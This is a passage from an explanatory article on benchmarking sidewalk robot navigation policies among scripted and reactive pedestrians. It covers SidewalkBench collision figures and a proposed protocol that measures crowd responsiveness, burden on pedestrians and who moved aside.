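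In Liu, He and colleagues' *SidewalkBench* (2026), scripted walkers do not cooperate. The benchmark calls these scenes "pedestrian-reactive", but the robot is the one that has to react. Each walker starts moving when the robot comes within a set distance:

| Encounter | What the walker does | Average success, nine models | Average rate of collisions with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | Walks straight at the robot from up to 20 m ahead | 17.4% | 38.8% |
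| Lateral | Crosses at right angles from within 4 m, at a speed that causes a collision if the robot doesn't change its velocity | 19.8% | 41.6% |
| Overtaking | Comes from behind and passes | 43.2% | 9.1% |

The frontal and lateral scenes would expose a policy that relies on people giving way. The overtaking scene reveals much less, because the walker passes the robot, which may do well just by holding its course.

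The averages also mix skill at avoiding people with skill at driving on a pavement. With nobody present, the nine models succeeded in only 38.5% of runs. ViNT, a general navigation model, collided with people in 0.2% of frontal runs but succeeded in only 0.6%, so its low collision rate doesn't show that it avoids people well. The two skills are easiest to tell apart in OpenPilot, which Liu, He and colleagues retrained on 1,000 hours of sidewalk driving. It succeeded in 81.8% of runs without people, 95.2% of overtaking runs, 34.8% of lateral runs and 16.4% of frontal runs, and it hit the walker in 82.6% of frontal runs.

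OpenPilot learned from recordings of robots that people drove remotely, not by trial and error in a simulator. Pedestrians in those recordings may well have stepped aside for the robot, and the model could have learned to expect this, but nobody has tested it. Liu, He and colleagues also tested the models on 105 long routes, where most of the walkers follow ORCA and do part of the work of avoiding collisions. A policy that relies on people giving way could therefore score too well on those routes.

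### A protocol that would catch it

No single crowd can show everything. People who ignore the robot expose its reliance on them but never bear any burden, while people who react can be burdened but prevent most of the collisions that would reveal the reliance. A test therefore needs both kinds, and preferably some in between. Researchers already carry out parts of such a test:

| Part of the test | Already practised | Still an inference |
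|---|---|---|
| Several levels of responsiveness, including zero | Shen and colleagues use three levels above zero, Santjoko and colleagues five crowds and Shi and colleagues three | That people who react late or only partly would expose further failures |
| The worst result, beside the average | Tan and colleagues report the worst-affected tenth of people | That the worst crowd's score should decide between policies |
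| Burden, from runs with and without the robot | Tan and colleagues do this for hand-written controllers and Agrawal and colleagues for learned policies | That burden would separate policies trained in different crowds |
| Who moved aside | Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025) measure this in simulation | That the measure would pick out a reactive-trained policy |

Testing at the different responsiveness levels requires little new work. *HiCrowd* (2026) already runs the same planners among ORCA pedestrians, who react, and among replayed people, who don't, partly because people may overlook a small robot. Detecting strong reliance on people giving way also takes few runs. A policy that collides in 40% of runs among non-reactive people has about a 0.15% chance of colliding fewer than five times in 30 runs. Showing that a policy is safe takes many more, since even 500 runs without a collision are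 compatible with a true collision rate of 0.6%.

Results for each crowd should stay separate. Debnath and colleagues trained their planners among reactive people and tested two of them in both kinds of crowd, with the following success rates:

| Planner | Reactive people | Non-reactive people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans around where people are heading | 92.01% | 65.70% | 78.86% |
| Plans around where people are now | 93.79% | 63.75% | 78.77% |

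The two planners' averages are almost identical, but one planner loses 26 points and the other 30, and their ranking changes with the crowd. The tests don't show how much of each loss comes from relying on people to give way, because no matching planner was trained among non-reactive people.

Choosing a policy only by its score in the worst crowd has drawbacks. A crowd in which nobody reacts is probably harsher than any real pavement, and a policy can do well in it by driving a long way around everyone. Some collisions there also happen because people walk into a stationary robot, so the count should separate active collisions from passive ones, as Vaglio and colleagues do. Reports should give path length and the burden on people in a reactive crowd alongside the worst-case score, so that developers can see how much the added safety worsened either one.

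In the standard 12 m square, simulated people pick a new goal whenever they reach one, so their total travel time has no fixed end. To measure burden there, a tester could instead compare the time each person takes to reach their first goal, using the same random choices in both runs.

Recording who moved aside is the least developed part of this testing. Probst and colleagues build on a measure called Responsibility, which is each agent's share in resolving a conflict, and add one called Engagement, which measures how an agent's actions make a conflict worse. They tested both in simulated encounters between pairs, groups and crowds. Vaglio and colleagues measure only the robot's yielding, as the percentage of time steps in which it stops when someone is in the zone ahead of it.

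A simple version needs only the recorded paths. In the head-on meeting at the start of this section, the tester extends both agents' original courses, which gives a sideways separation of zero. Replacing only the robot's extended course with its real path gives 0.1 m, and replacing only the person's gives 0.6 m. The robot therefore supplied a seventh of the separation. One encounter is weak evidence, since people sometimes move first out of politeness. If the robot's share stays that low across hundreds of encounters, and its collision rate climbs as people become less responsive, it is relying on them to give way.
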